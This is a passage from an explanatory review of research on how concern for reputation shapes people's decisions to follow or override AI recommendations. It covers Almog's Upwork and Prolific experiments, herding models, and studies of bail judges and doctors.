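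A lower rating for identical work could be rational rather than prejudiced if less skilled people used AI more. But most of these experiments asked for first impressions of fictional strangers, who had no true level of skill to compare the ratings with. The penalty may also have shrunk since then. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) argues that a person's use of AI tools reveals less about them when the tools become standard practice.

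### The Upwork experiment

The studies above measured opinions, mostly about people who had produced something with generative AI. An overseer instead receives a recommendation and must accept or reject it. The 450 freelancers who sorted blurred images for Almog did the same, and their chance of a better-paid second job depended on an evaluator.

Almog hired the workers in July 2025 through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, in the name of a company called BuildingAI. All lived in the United States and had experience in data annotation or similar work. The job paid $10 for sorting 50 images into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck, and took about 30 minutes. According to the instructions, the AI was right 85% of the time, might do well on images people find difficult, and occasionally missed ones that look easy. Thirty percent of the workers would be invited back, chosen partly on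 scores from a human resources (HR) specialist.

Almog randomly assigned the workers to three conditions. In the private condition, workers were told that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. In the public condition, they were told that the specialist would also see their reliance on the AI. The third condition was the same as the public one, except that workers also read that the company had assured the specialist that every candidate had been carefully screened and had a solid record on Upwork.

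All workers also read that the specialist's job was to pick those who would be most accurate in another session of the same task with the same AI. This should have made reliance matter much less, because the specialist already had each worker's accuracy. Almog fixed the number of second jobs so that workers would not fear that using the AI might reduce the work available.

Whether a worker got a second job depended on both the score and luck. The chance ranged from 22% for workers in the lowest tenth of scores to 40% for those in the highest tenth, but the workers did not know the formula.

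### When to switch to the AI's answer

Almog's model of the worker's choice covers only rounds in which the AI disagrees with the worker. Let κ be the AI's accuracy and p the worker's confidence in their own answer. Switching to the AI's answer changes the expected number of correct answers by κ − p and adds one to the number of times the worker has visibly relied on the AI.

Let d be the penalty that the worker expects for one more switch, measured in correct answers. If d is 0.2, the worker expects five extra switches to hurt their score as much as one mistake. Switching is then worthwhile when κ − p is greater than d, or in other words when

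p < κ − d.

When the evaluator cannot see reliance, d is zero and this becomes the rule for efficient use. With κ = 0.85 and d = 0.2, the worker switches only if they are less than 65% sure of their own answer. A worker who is 75% sure would switch if the evaluator couldn't see it, so keeping their answer lowers expected accuracy on that image by 10 percentage points.

The model allows d to be negative. This would happen if workers expected evaluators to admire the use of AI, and they would then switch too readily, which also lowers accuracy. Almog takes the penalty that workers expect as given, whereas Weitzner derives it from what an evaluator could rationally infer. When visibility deters a worker from switching, the benefit lost should never exceed d, because workers should give up only the switches that would help them least.

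### Less reliance and lower accuracy

Workers in the private condition switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of rounds. Workers in the other two conditions, which Almog combines because their results were nearly identical, switched in 26.2%. The AI disagreed with the worker in about 47% of rounds, so workers switched in about 64% of disagreements in the private condition and 56% in the other two. Final accuracy was 79.1% in the private condition and 76.4% in the others. Both differences were statistically significant at the 1% level and remained stable over the 50 rounds. Almog found no sign that gender, ethnicity, education or experience on the platform made a difference.

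Workers whose reliance was visible did not make up for the lost advice through extra effort or better judgment. They spent slightly longer on their first answers, about 23 seconds compared with 21 (significant only at the 10% level), but those answers were no more accurate. They were also no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. They were about as accurate as the private group when they switched and less accurate when they did not.

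As a further check, Almog cancelled a random 14% of the private group's switches to the AI's recommendation. The group's accuracy gain from using the AI then fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3-point gain of workers whose reliance was visible. Making reliance visible therefore reduced the gain about as much as cancelling those switches at random.

This pattern is hard to reconcile with workers knowing how reliable their own answers are. Reliance fell by 4.3 points and accuracy by 2.7, so each forgone switch to the AI's answer meant about 0.6 fewer correct answers. If workers had judged their own reliability correctly, the penalty d would have to be at least that large, and someone who was only 30% sure of their own answer would have rejected an AI that is right 85% of the time.

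A likelier explanation is that the workers were much less accurate than they felt. Their first answers were right about 56% of the time, 29 points less often than the AI's. That whole difference comes from the 47% of rounds in which the two disagreed, so the AI was about 62 points more accurate in those rounds. Two different answers cannot both be right, so the workers' first answers were correct in at most about 19% of disagreements. A worker who feels 70% sure but is right 19% of the time can apply the threshold rule perfectly and still lose a lot of accuracy.

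Always following the AI would have produced about 85% correct answers. The private group fell about 5.9 percentage points short of this, and the group whose reliance the specialist could see fell 8.6 points short. Visibility therefore accounts for a little under a third of the second group's shortfall. The rest also occurred when reliance was hidden. Overconfidence could explain it, as could the wish for the AI to be wrong that Lagziel and Tsodikovich describe. That wish cannot explain the difference between the groups, because it would affect private decisions too.

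No worker was more accurate than the AI before seeing its recommendations. With its help, 24.7% of the private group and 18.5% of the others scored above 85%, which Almog treats as successful collaboration. Some of them were probably lucky, since a worker whose true accuracy is 80% has about a one in five chance of scoring above 85% on 50 images.

### Why reassurance did not help

The message about the workers' good records made no measurable difference to the effect. Compared with the private group, reliance was 4.0 points lower in the public condition and 4.6 points lower with the message, while accuracy was 2.8 and 2.6 points lower, respectively. Almog had expected the message to weaken the effect, because if relying on AI hurts workers by raising doubts about their quality, an evaluator who is already sure of that quality should learn less from it.

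In a later questionnaire, workers often said that the reassuring message raised the specialist's expectations, and that they tried to meet those expectations by using the AI less. Almog concludes that workers still care about their image even when they are confident that the evaluator recognises their quality, and compares the message to a longer working relationship.

The comparison is weak because the message described all candidates as good. They were still competing for a limited number of second jobs, so this praise did not protect any of them from a low ranking. A manager who has worked with someone for years knows about that particular person and could give less weight to a single statistic. The experiment did not test this kind of knowledge.

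### What workers thought reliance would reveal

After the last image, Almog gave the workers an unexpected choice. The company would leave public feedback on their Upwork profiles, where future employers could read it, and each worker could pick one sentence to include, praising their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. In the two conditions where reliance was visible, workers also read that the feedback would show whether they had used the AI more or less than average. Almog reminded them that heavy reliance might worry future employers and that the sentence could help ease that worry.

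| Sentence chosen | Private condition | Visible reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Skill | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Confidence in own judgment | 11.9% | 25.8% |

Effort remained the most popular choice, but the share who chose confidence more than doubled. Almog takes this as evidence that workers fear relying heavily on AI makes them look unsure of their own judgment. In the questionnaire, 283 workers rated how important it was to signal each trait to employers. For work in general, they put effort first and confidence last, but for work with AI they put confidence first.

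The feedback choice is weaker evidence than the switching, because some workers may have just followed a hint in the reminder. It told them that heavy reliance could be a problem and suggested that their choice could help solve it. A sentence about trusting one's own judgment is the most direct answer to a report of heavy AI use. The reminder cannot explain the drop in reliance or accuracy, because it came after all 50 images.

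The feedback never included the information about AI use. Northwestern University's human subjects committee worried that including it could harm the workers, so Almog let the workers object and promised to remove the information for everyone if anyone did. About 30% of them objected.

Confidence in their own judgment was a poor trait for workers to advertise for this job, because their main mistake was trusting themselves too often when the AI disagreed. An employer who wanted accurate labels would have done better to hire people who deferred to the AI more.

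### Workers judge each other

The workers who expected evaluators to penalize reliance did so themselves when they became evaluators. At the start of the second job, 93 returning workers from the two visible conditions scored 20 profiles of other returning workers. Each profile showed only accuracy and reliance in the first job. Each evaluator would later be paired with one of these workers, with a higher chance of getting those they had ranked higher, and would earn $0.25 for each correct answer the partner gave. Evaluators therefore had a financial reason to care only about future accuracy.

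Each additional percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, and each additional percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36 points. Three extra switches therefore lowered the score slightly more than one wrong answer did. On these weights, a worker with 80% accuracy who switched in 10% of rounds would outscore one with 90% accuracy who switched in 50%. When Almog estimated the weights separately for each evaluator, reliance had a statistically significant effect on the scores given by 70 evaluators, and the effect was negative for 69 of them.

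The 0.36 can serve as an estimate of d. If workers expected the HR specialist to use the same weights, they should have switched only when they were less than 49% sure, instead of 85%.

The penalty may have been rational. Fifty images are a small sample, so final accuracy is a noisy measure of ability, and an evaluator has reason to use other clues. If two workers had the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably got more images right unaided. But unaided skill matters less when the AI will be available again, and most workers would have gained by switching more in the first job.

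The exercise makes it less likely that workers simply misjudged what others think, since most of them disliked reliance on AI themselves. If they had wrongly expected evaluators to dislike it, telling them the truth might have solved the problem. However, all 93 evaluators had read the earlier reminder that heavy reliance might worry employers, which may have influenced how some of them scored others. Workers from the private condition, who had not read the reminder, did not score anyone.

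### Embarrassment without career concerns

People may also hide their reliance on AI because being judged is unpleasant, even when nothing depends on the judgment. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) tested this motive separately with 220 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific. They did 50 rounds of the same task with the same stated AI accuracy of 85%. They earned $7, plus $5 if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct. Neither their pay nor any future work depended on the impression they made.

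All participants had to join a one- or two-minute video call at the end to find out whether they had won the bonus. Half knew from the start that the researcher on the call would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. Almog hosted every call and followed a script, and the instructions described the review in neutral terms.

The effect was about as large as on Upwork:

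| | Upwork, private | Upwork, visible | Prolific, no review | Prolific, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI, all rounds | 30.5% | 26.2% | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% | 80.9% | 78.2% |
| The AI alone | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Before the call, 42 of the 110 participants who expected a review said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 who did not expect one. Those who expected a review also seem to have known that they were using the AI badly, since only 38 strongly agreed that they had made good use of it, compared with 55 in the other group.

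In an exploratory analysis, the review affected only participants who were not white. The difference in AI use was 9.6 percentage points. If this pattern is general, visible reliance could put some groups at a disadvantage. But the Upwork experiment, which had twice as many participants, found no difference by ethnicity, so the result may be due to chance or to something specific to face-to-face calls.

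The effect therefore does not require career concerns, though they may still have contributed to it on Upwork. The Prolific participants expected to meet their observer on camera, while the HR specialist on Upwork saw only anonymous profiles and never met the workers. Embarrassment was probably weaker on Upwork, and concern about future work stronger. Subtracting one effect from the other would not isolate the career motive, because the two samples also behaved differently when nobody could see their reliance. In that condition, Prolific participants switched more often when the AI disagreed.

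Why people reject the AI's advice matters to an employer who wants them to use it well. Someone who rejects advice to win a promotion will probably stop once promotions no longer depend on how often they take it, but someone who rejects it out of embarrassment may continue as long as anybody is watching.

### From image labelling to professional work

Almog's measurements on Upwork show how workers behaved when they expected an evaluator to penalise reliance on AI, not how the evaluator actually scored them. A single HR specialist, also hired on Upwork, scored everyone. The workers knew almost nothing about this person, so they had to guess from their general idea of what such people think. Workers who knew that their manager used AI every day might expect a smaller penalty, or even a reward, in line with what Reif and colleagues found among hiring managers.

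Also, few people take professional pride in recognising a blurred picture of a bear. Almog argues that the experiments probably understate the effect in real workplaces, because many jobs are more closely tied to intelligence and expertise, and evaluators there judge more than accuracy on one fixed task. The skill ratings that clinicians gave at Johns Hopkins support this argument. But a hospital or a court usually knows much more about its staff than two percentages, so each new piece of information should change their reputation less.

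The loss of accuracy generalizes less readily to other settings than the drop in reliance does. On Upwork, the AI was more accurate than every worker, and far more accurate when they disagreed, so almost any additional override was likely to be a mistake. Among radiologists who are nearly as accurate as their software, the same drop in reliance would reduce accuracy less. If they had been accepting its advice too readily, being watched could make their decisions more accurate.

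## When following the AI is the safer choice for a reputation

An overseer who follows an AI's wrong advice can point to the AI as an excuse, which someone who wrongly overrides it can't do. Fear of being wrong without that excuse can make people follow advice they have good reason to reject. In Weitzner's model, following the AI doesn't offer this protection, because a mistake shared with the AI hurts a forecaster's reputation more than one made alone. Whether a shared mistake excuses anyone depends on what skilled people would have done in the same case and on which mistakes the evaluator finds out about.

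### Copying others when unsure of one's own skill

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows why managers who worry about their reputation in the labour market may copy each other's investments and ignore substantial information of their own. In the paper's model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each privately receives a good or bad signal about the investment. A skilled manager's signal is informative and a less skilled manager's is noise, but neither manager knows whether she is skilled. Employers in the labour market see both decisions and the eventual profit or loss.

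The model also assumes that skilled managers tend to make the same mistakes, because they respond to the same real evidence and it sometimes misleads them. Agreement is then a sign of skill, even when both managers are wrong.

Suppose half of all managers are skilled. Their signals are right 80% of the time, less skilled managers' signals are right 50% of the time, and investments are equally likely to succeed or fail. The first manager has invested, and the second has received a bad signal. The table shows the second manager's reputation after each decision if the market assumes she follows her signal. It compares independent signals with the extreme case in which all skilled managers receive the same signal.

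| Second manager | Independent signals | Skilled managers share a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Invests too, right | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Invests too, wrong | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Refuses, right | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Refuses, wrong | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Expected reputation if she invests | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Expected reputation if she refuses | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The two conflicting signals cancel out, so the investment has an even chance of success. The second manager has no reason to prefer either decision if the signals are independent, but she does much better by copying if they are shared, mainly because being wrong alone is so damaging. Once evaluators expect every second manager to copy, copying reveals nothing, so her reputation stays at 0.5, still better than 0.33.

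The result does not depend on shared mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that the tie in the independent case occurs only when success and failure are equally likely beforehand. If 60% of investments succeed, the conflicting signals leave the chance of success at 60%. Investing then gives the second manager an expected reputation of 0.48 and refusing gives 0.42, even with independent signals. But if a success earns $1 million and a failure loses $2 million, the investment loses $200,000 on average, and the investors would want her to refuse. Her reputation still favors investing because it suffers equally from either kind of wrong call, whereas the investors lose more from a failed investment than from a missed success.

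An AI could take the place of the first manager if its mistakes resemble those of skilled people. This is plausible for software trained on specialists' diagnoses, since it may miss the same faint clots they miss. Weitzner instead assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the forecaster's and that forecasters know their own skill.

The excess overrides in the forecasting example disappear if only the assumption about errors changes. Suppose the accuracies stay the same, but skilled forecasters are wrong only when the AI is wrong too. A forecaster whose override fails must then be less skilled. If the manager expects everyone to use the AI efficiently, a less skilled forecaster who disagrees with the AI expects a reputation of 0.43 from following it and 0.33 from overriding it. She therefore follows it, and overall accuracy reaches the full 82.5%.

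If forecasters also don't know their own skill, the incentive to agree can be so strong that even those with good reasons to disagree keep quiet. A newly hired overseer whose AI was trained by the best people in the field is in roughly this position.

### A recommendation as a costly default

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, assume that a mistake is worse for the overseer if it went against the recommendation, and work out the consequences. They do not model what an evaluator would infer. One justification for the assumption is that a bad outcome after a departure from the advice may trigger an audit, a public outcry or a malpractice suit. The other is psychological and applies even if nobody is watching. If people treat the recommended action as a reference point and weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, they behave as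 if a mistake against the advice were twice as bad.

The overseer in the model chooses between a safe and a risky action, such as detaining or releasing a defendant before trial. Let p be the probability that the defendant, if released, would commit a crime or miss a court date. Let a be the cost of detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, and b the cost of releasing someone who does. Releasing has an expected cost of pb and detaining has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, so the judge should release whenever

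p ≤ a / (a + b).

Now suppose the AI recommends detention, and that a bad release against its advice costs the judge an extra D. The judge then compares p(b + D) with (1 − p)a, and releases only if

p ≤ a / (a + b + D).

If a and b are both 1 and D is 8, the limit falls from 50% to 10%. The recommendation may also have usefully improved the judge's estimate of p, but the lower limit only distorts her decisions, because it makes her detain people she believes it would be better to release. As D grows, she must be closer to certain before she departs from the advice.

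McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the loss with an example in which the judge and the AI see different evidence. Each has a score drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the defendant would cause trouble if the two scores add up to at least 1. The AI doesn't show its score but recommends detention when it is above a cut-off. With the costs above, the shares of wrong decisions are as follows:

| What the judge receives | No extra cost (D = 0) | Extra cost (D = 8) |
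|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 25% | 25% |
| "Release" or "detain", cut-off at 0.5 | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| "Release" or "detain", best cut-off | 12.5% | 15.5% |
| "Release", "don't know" or "detain", best cut-offs | 8.3% | 9.6% |

Over-compliance therefore wastes almost a third of the benefit of the two-way advice. If the judge also faced a similar extra penalty for detaining people against a recommendation to release, and both penalties were very large, the error rate would return to 25% and the advice would be worthless. With a less well-informed AI, the judge could do worse than with no advice.

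McLaughlin and Spiess propose giving the distorting recommendation less often. In the example, the cut-off for recommending detention should rise from 0.5 to about 0.62. The AI would then recommend release for some people whom it would detain if it made the decisions itself. This leaves the judge free to use her own evidence in more cases, though it reduces the error rate by only one percentage point.

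Letting the AI answer "don't know" helps much more. It gives the judge finer information about the AI's score, and by assumption nobody can blame her for contradicting an AI that made no recommendation. The error rate falls by 5.9 points with an extra cost and by 4.2 without one.

Some systems show a risk score, which people may read as a recommendation if it is high or low. For these systems, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding scores in the middle of the range, which are the least useful for deciding what to do but can still tip the decision. If the judge had no extra penalty to fear, hiding these scores would only do harm.

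The designer needs to know roughly how large D is to apply either remedy well. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the cut-off should move away from the distorting recommendation, but their proof covers only small extra costs and requires some technical conditions. They also assume that overseers understand how the AI chooses its recommendations. A judge who thought "release" was what the AI would choose on its own would misread the adjusted advice.

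### Mistakes that nobody sees

The extra penalty is usually larger for one kind of mistake than the other, because some mistakes never come to light. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the mistake is public, but if the judge detains someone who would have caused no trouble, nobody finds out because the defendant had no chance to prove it. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that hiring has the same one-sided feedback, since a manager has to answer for a bad hire but never sees how well a rejected applicant would have done. Similarly, a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may have to argue with an insurer but is unlikely to face a lawsuit.

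Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, analyse the general problem without an AI. An expert recommends either a safe or a risky action. The safe action reveals nothing about her ability, so her reputation stays where it is. The risky one visibly succeeds or fails. The expert recommends it only if the probability of success is at least

reputation lost by failing / (reputation gained by succeeding + reputation lost by failing).

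The radiologist in the opening example has a reputation of 0.5, which could rise to 0.6 or fall to 0.2. She would need to be 75% sure before taking a risk, since 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75. If her reputation were 0.9, the same accuracies would move it to 0.93 or 0.69, and she would need to be 87% sure. Lukyanov and Vlasova derive this caution among highly regarded experts from the condition that, as reputation rises, failure becomes more damaging relative to the benefit of success. Senior experts should then take fewer risks than junior ones but succeed more often when they do.

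An AI's recommendation can change how much reputation is at stake. Suppose success with the risky action would raise the expert's reputation by 0.1. If the AI also favoured that action and failure therefore lowered her reputation by only 0.1, she would need to be just 50% sure of success to choose it. If the AI had advised against it and failure lowered her reputation by 0.4, she would need to be 80% sure. The same formula can include Weitzner's effect, because success against the AI's advice might raise her reputation by more than 0.1. A gain of 0.4 would bring the requirement back down to 50%.

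The assumption that safe choices leave a reputation unchanged is convenient but strong, because an evaluator who tracked an expert's choices would learn something about one who never took a risk. The assumption seems most realistic for evaluators such as voters, who hear about a released defendant's crime but not about how many people a judge detains.

### Bail judges in Kentucky

If an AI can share the blame, a recommendation to take the risky action should make people more willing to take it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tested this with about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013. Judges decided by phone, usually within minutes, whether a defendant had to post money to leave jail. A checklist gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points for the risk of being rearrested or missing court. The officer on the phone could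 tell the judge whether this risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24).

In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The method for calculating risk levels did not change. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". If recommendations matter only for the information they contain, this one should have had no effect, because judges could already learn the risk level.

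Albright's model explains why the recommendation might have an effect anyway. A judge expects some criticism for detaining people and much more for releasing someone who goes on to offend. Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and a bad release brings the judge ten times as much criticism as a detention. She then releases without money bail only if the risk of misconduct is below 5%. If the recommendation halves the criticism for a bad release, the limit doubles to 10%. An earlier version of Albright's paper (2024) calls this protection "reputational cover".

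To measure the effect, Albright compared the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, an increase of about half. The groups showed no sign of diverging beforehand, although only a few months of earlier data were available.

A separate comparison covered defendants close to the line between 13 and 14 points, who had almost the same predicted risk. After the law took effect, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Part of this gap came from the words "moderate" and "high", and from differences in criminal records. Before the law, when there was no recommendation, the gap was 6.5 percentage points. The difference between the two gaps, 6.2 percentage points, is a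 rise of about 40% from a base of 16%.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had perhaps ignored before. Albright estimated how often judges had already used the levels by comparing cases on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same. They seem to have used them in about 80% of cases before the law. Adjusting for the cases in which they had not leaves an effect of 30–40% near the upper line. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 points for people whom judges could easily have recognised as low-risk without a checklist, namely those charged with misdemeanours who had none of the listed risk factors.

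This is good evidence that the recommendation did more than convey a prediction, but weaker evidence that judges followed it to avoid blame. They may have felt bound to respect the wishes of the state legislature, which issued the recommendation, or found it easier to follow than to give a reason for departing from it. Albright supports the blame explanation with anecdotes, such as New York judges who said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to.

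Even with this protection, Kentucky's judges required money bail in about half of the cases where they were advised not to. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal association, full compliance would have raised the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points.

Greater compliance also does not show that the judges were making worse decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess note that when an overseer's priorities differ from the designer's, a tendency to follow the recommendation can improve decisions. One-sided feedback gives judges a reason to detain too many people, and a recommendation to release counteracts it. But the cut-off of 14 points was a policy choice. Albright calculates that a cut-off of about 4 would have matched how often judges were already lenient.

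### Judges before an election

A judge who fears voters should follow the AI more closely when an election is near, at least when it recommends detention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges who set bail with advice from an algorithm and had to win competitive partisan elections. They compared judges who were up for re-election in 2017 with judges who were not, quarter by quarter before and after the vote. The sample in their online appendix covers 38,953 cases between November 2016 and July 2019, heard by 55 judges, 17 of them up for re-election.

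The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases. Over the whole period, judges released 67% of the defendants it recommended detaining and 88% of those it recommended releasing. They overrode it in 23% of all cases.

Just before the election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny through partisan elections won't make judges use predictive algorithms more effectively.

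The timing is hard to explain without the election, because neither the judges' skill nor the quality of the AI should change with the electoral calendar. But judges may have become harsher before the vote for reasons unrelated to the AI. A judge who wanted to look tough would override more recommendations to release, while one who followed the AI for protection would override fewer. An increase in detentions among high-risk defendants fits both motives. The result also comes from only 17 judges and one election.

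Scrutiny had the opposite effect on Almog's Upwork workers, but their evaluator saw how often they relied on the AI, while a voter is more likely to hear about one terrible release. Judges also release two-thirds of the people the AI would detain, so fear of blame doesn't always dominate. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* finds that 90% of judges who can override the algorithm do worse than it does, so more compliance before an election might even have helped.

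### Doctors and the fear of a lawsuit

For a doctor, the evaluator may be a court, and a malpractice suit can cost money and damage a reputation. *Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) models how this affects whether a doctor consults an AI. The doctor chooses between a standard treatment, such as the usual dose of a cancer drug, and a nonstandard one that is better for some patients. She can first ask an AI which to use. Her insurer may pay for the consultation, and the nonstandard treatment may bring in more revenue.

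Dai and Singh compare two legal rules. Under the prevailing rule, the standard treatment always protects the doctor. If she chooses the nonstandard treatment and it harms the patient, the AI's advice is evidence that raises or lowers her liability. Under a rule some experts propose, following the AI becomes the new standard of care.

| AI recommends | Doctor chooses | Liable for harm, prevailing rule | Liable for harm, proposed rule |
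|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | No | No |
| Standard | Nonstandard | Yes | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Standard | No | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | Yes, but less | No |

Only the proposed rule always makes following the AI the safest choice. The prevailing rule encourages doctors to choose the standard treatment, whatever the AI recommends.

Under both rules, doctors consult the AI too often in easy cases and sometimes avoid it in harder ones where it could help. Consider a doctor who intends to prescribe the nonstandard treatment whatever the AI recommends. If she consults it, she risks harming the patient after the AI has advised against the treatment. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a wrong treatment always does harm. If she is 95% sure of her choice, the probability of that outcome is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, and the payment for using the AI may be worth the risk. If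 she is only 70% sure, the probability is 24%, and she may prefer not to consult it. Tinglong Dai told Johns Hopkins Medicine that physicians overuse AI "when they expect it to agree with their assessment".

A more accurate AI can make the problem worse. If its accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, the chance that the doctor who is 70% sure is wrong and the AI contradicts her rises from 24% to 28.5%. In the model, paying for the AI only when the doctor follows it reduces overuse. Neither legal rule is better for every patient.

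The model's proposed rule is not the law in England, according to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026). English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and whether that opinion has a logical basis. Berz argues that an AI's better average accuracy does not by itself oblige a doctor to use it or defer to it. A duty would arise only if an institution had endorsed the system and the doctor could learn enough about it to make an informed judgment. Berz cites other legal scholars who expect malpractice law to require the use of machines that are demonstrably better than human diagnosticians.

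Following the AI doesn't guarantee safety either. Dai and Singh quote a legal analysis in which Maliha and colleagues warn that doctors who rely on AI in good faith may still be liable if their actions fall below the standard of care.

A doctor's documentation of an override may matter more than the override itself. English judges treat clinical guidelines as evidence of reasonable practice, and Berz explains that a doctor who departs from a protocol without explanation invites an inference of negligence. If a hospital wrote an AI's recommendations into its protocols, an unexplained override would presumably carry the same risk. A doctor who recorded a good reason at the time would be in a stronger position. Such a rule penalizes careless overrides more than considered ones, unlike the fixed D of McLaughlin and Spiess.

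### Which error is more likely

Lagziel and Tsodikovich's ratio, which rises with the reward for being right alone and falls with the penalty for being wrong alone, offers a common measure of the two pulls. If the ratio is r, an overseer who disagrees with the AI overrides it when the probability that she is right and the AI is wrong is above 1 / (1 + r). The examples in this section and the forecasting example give very different values:

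| Example | Ratio | How sure the overseer must be to override |
|---|---|---|
| Weitzner's forecaster | 2 | 33% |
| Scharfstein and Stein, independent signals | 1 | 50% |
| Scharfstein and Stein, shared signals | 0.14 | 88% |
| McLaughlin and Spiess, D = 8 | 0.11 | 90% |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding the AI improves accuracy only when the AI is more than 50% likely to be wrong. Overseers are more likely to override too often when they know how skilled they are, when skilled people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and when the evaluator sees the AI's advice and rewards successful dissent. The evaluator must also learn the outcome whether the overseer follows or overrides the AI, or at least associate frequent agreement with low skill, as Almog's evaluators did. A sales forecaster whose predictions can all be checked against actual sales fits these conditions well.

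Overseers are more likely to over-comply when they are unsure of their own skill and the AI makes the mistakes that skilled people make. They are also more likely to do so when an institution endorses the recommendation, so that they must justify overriding it but not following it. One-sided feedback adds to this tendency if the AI recommends the action whose mistakes stay hidden. If the AI recommends the riskier action, the same feedback encourages overrides, as it may have done in Kentucky.

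One person can therefore follow the AI too often in some cases and override it too often in others. Suppose a radiologist dismisses an AI's alert and the patient later collapses from a clot. The alert is on record, and she has to explain why she ignored it. If she instead wrongly reports a clot where the AI found none, the patient takes an unnecessary blood thinner and perhaps nobody learns of the mistake. Concern for her reputation would lead her to accept too many of the AI's alerts and override too many of its negative results. Her overall override rate could still look normal, because the first error lowers it and the second raises it.

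## How far reputation explains overrides in courts, hospitals and hiring

Studies find that many judges, radiologists and hiring managers gain little from advice that is more accurate than their own judgment. Concern for reputation is only one possible cause. Overseers may be overconfident, or may count the same evidence twice, once in their own judgment and again in the AI's advice. They may also have information the AI lacks, or care about outcomes other than the one it predicts.

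These causes should leave different patterns in the data:

| Cause of the overrides | How the overrides turn out | If the evaluator could no longer see them |
|---|---|---|
| Information the AI lacks | Better than the advice | No change |
| Different goals | Worse on the AI's measure, better on the overseer's | No change |
| Overconfidence | Worse than the advice | No change |
| Counting evidence twice | Some decisions are worse than with no advice at all | No change |
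| Concern for reputation | Worse than the advice, mostly among less skilled overseers | Fewer overrides, or more where overseers had followed the AI for protection |

Field studies can usually measure how overrides turn out, but not what would happen if evaluators could no longer see the overrides. They can therefore test whether people override because they have useful information or different goals, but they cannot easily distinguish concern for reputation from overconfidence.

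### Overrides that make decisions worse

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm added up points for factors such as prior convictions and age at first arrest. It recommended detaining the defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest, about 16% of them. Judges released 54% of this group and detained 12% of those the algorithm recommended releasing, so they overrode it in 18% of all cases.

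Some judges override the algorithm because they are more lenient or stricter than its designers. To exclude this difference in goals, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct that would follow if the algorithm released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

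The judge will have detained some of the people in that 80%, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so all judges see similar defendants, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. Angelova and colleagues compared misconduct among defendants below each score across judges with different release rates, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below that score had been released.

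At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report the same main results in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

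Different goals don't seem to explain the result. It was similar for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests taken separately, and for defendants of different races and ages. The figures for violent arrests also count against one reputational explanation, that judges accept many minor failures to prevent the crimes that make the news, because such judges should have done well on violent crime.

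Judges had information that the algorithm lacked, such as a pretrial officer's note that the defendant might threaten a witness. To find out whether they used it well, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from only the information the algorithm had. Skilled judges made better decisions than the model predicted for them, so their extra information helped. Less skilled judges made worse decisions than predicted, and would have done better by applying their usual rules consistently and ignoring everything else.

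Skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for similar-looking defendants. Weitzner's model predicts roughly this pattern, because less skilled overseers imitate skilled ones and can be distinguished only by their results. But a judge who wrongly believes she is skilled would behave the same way even if she didn't care about her reputation.

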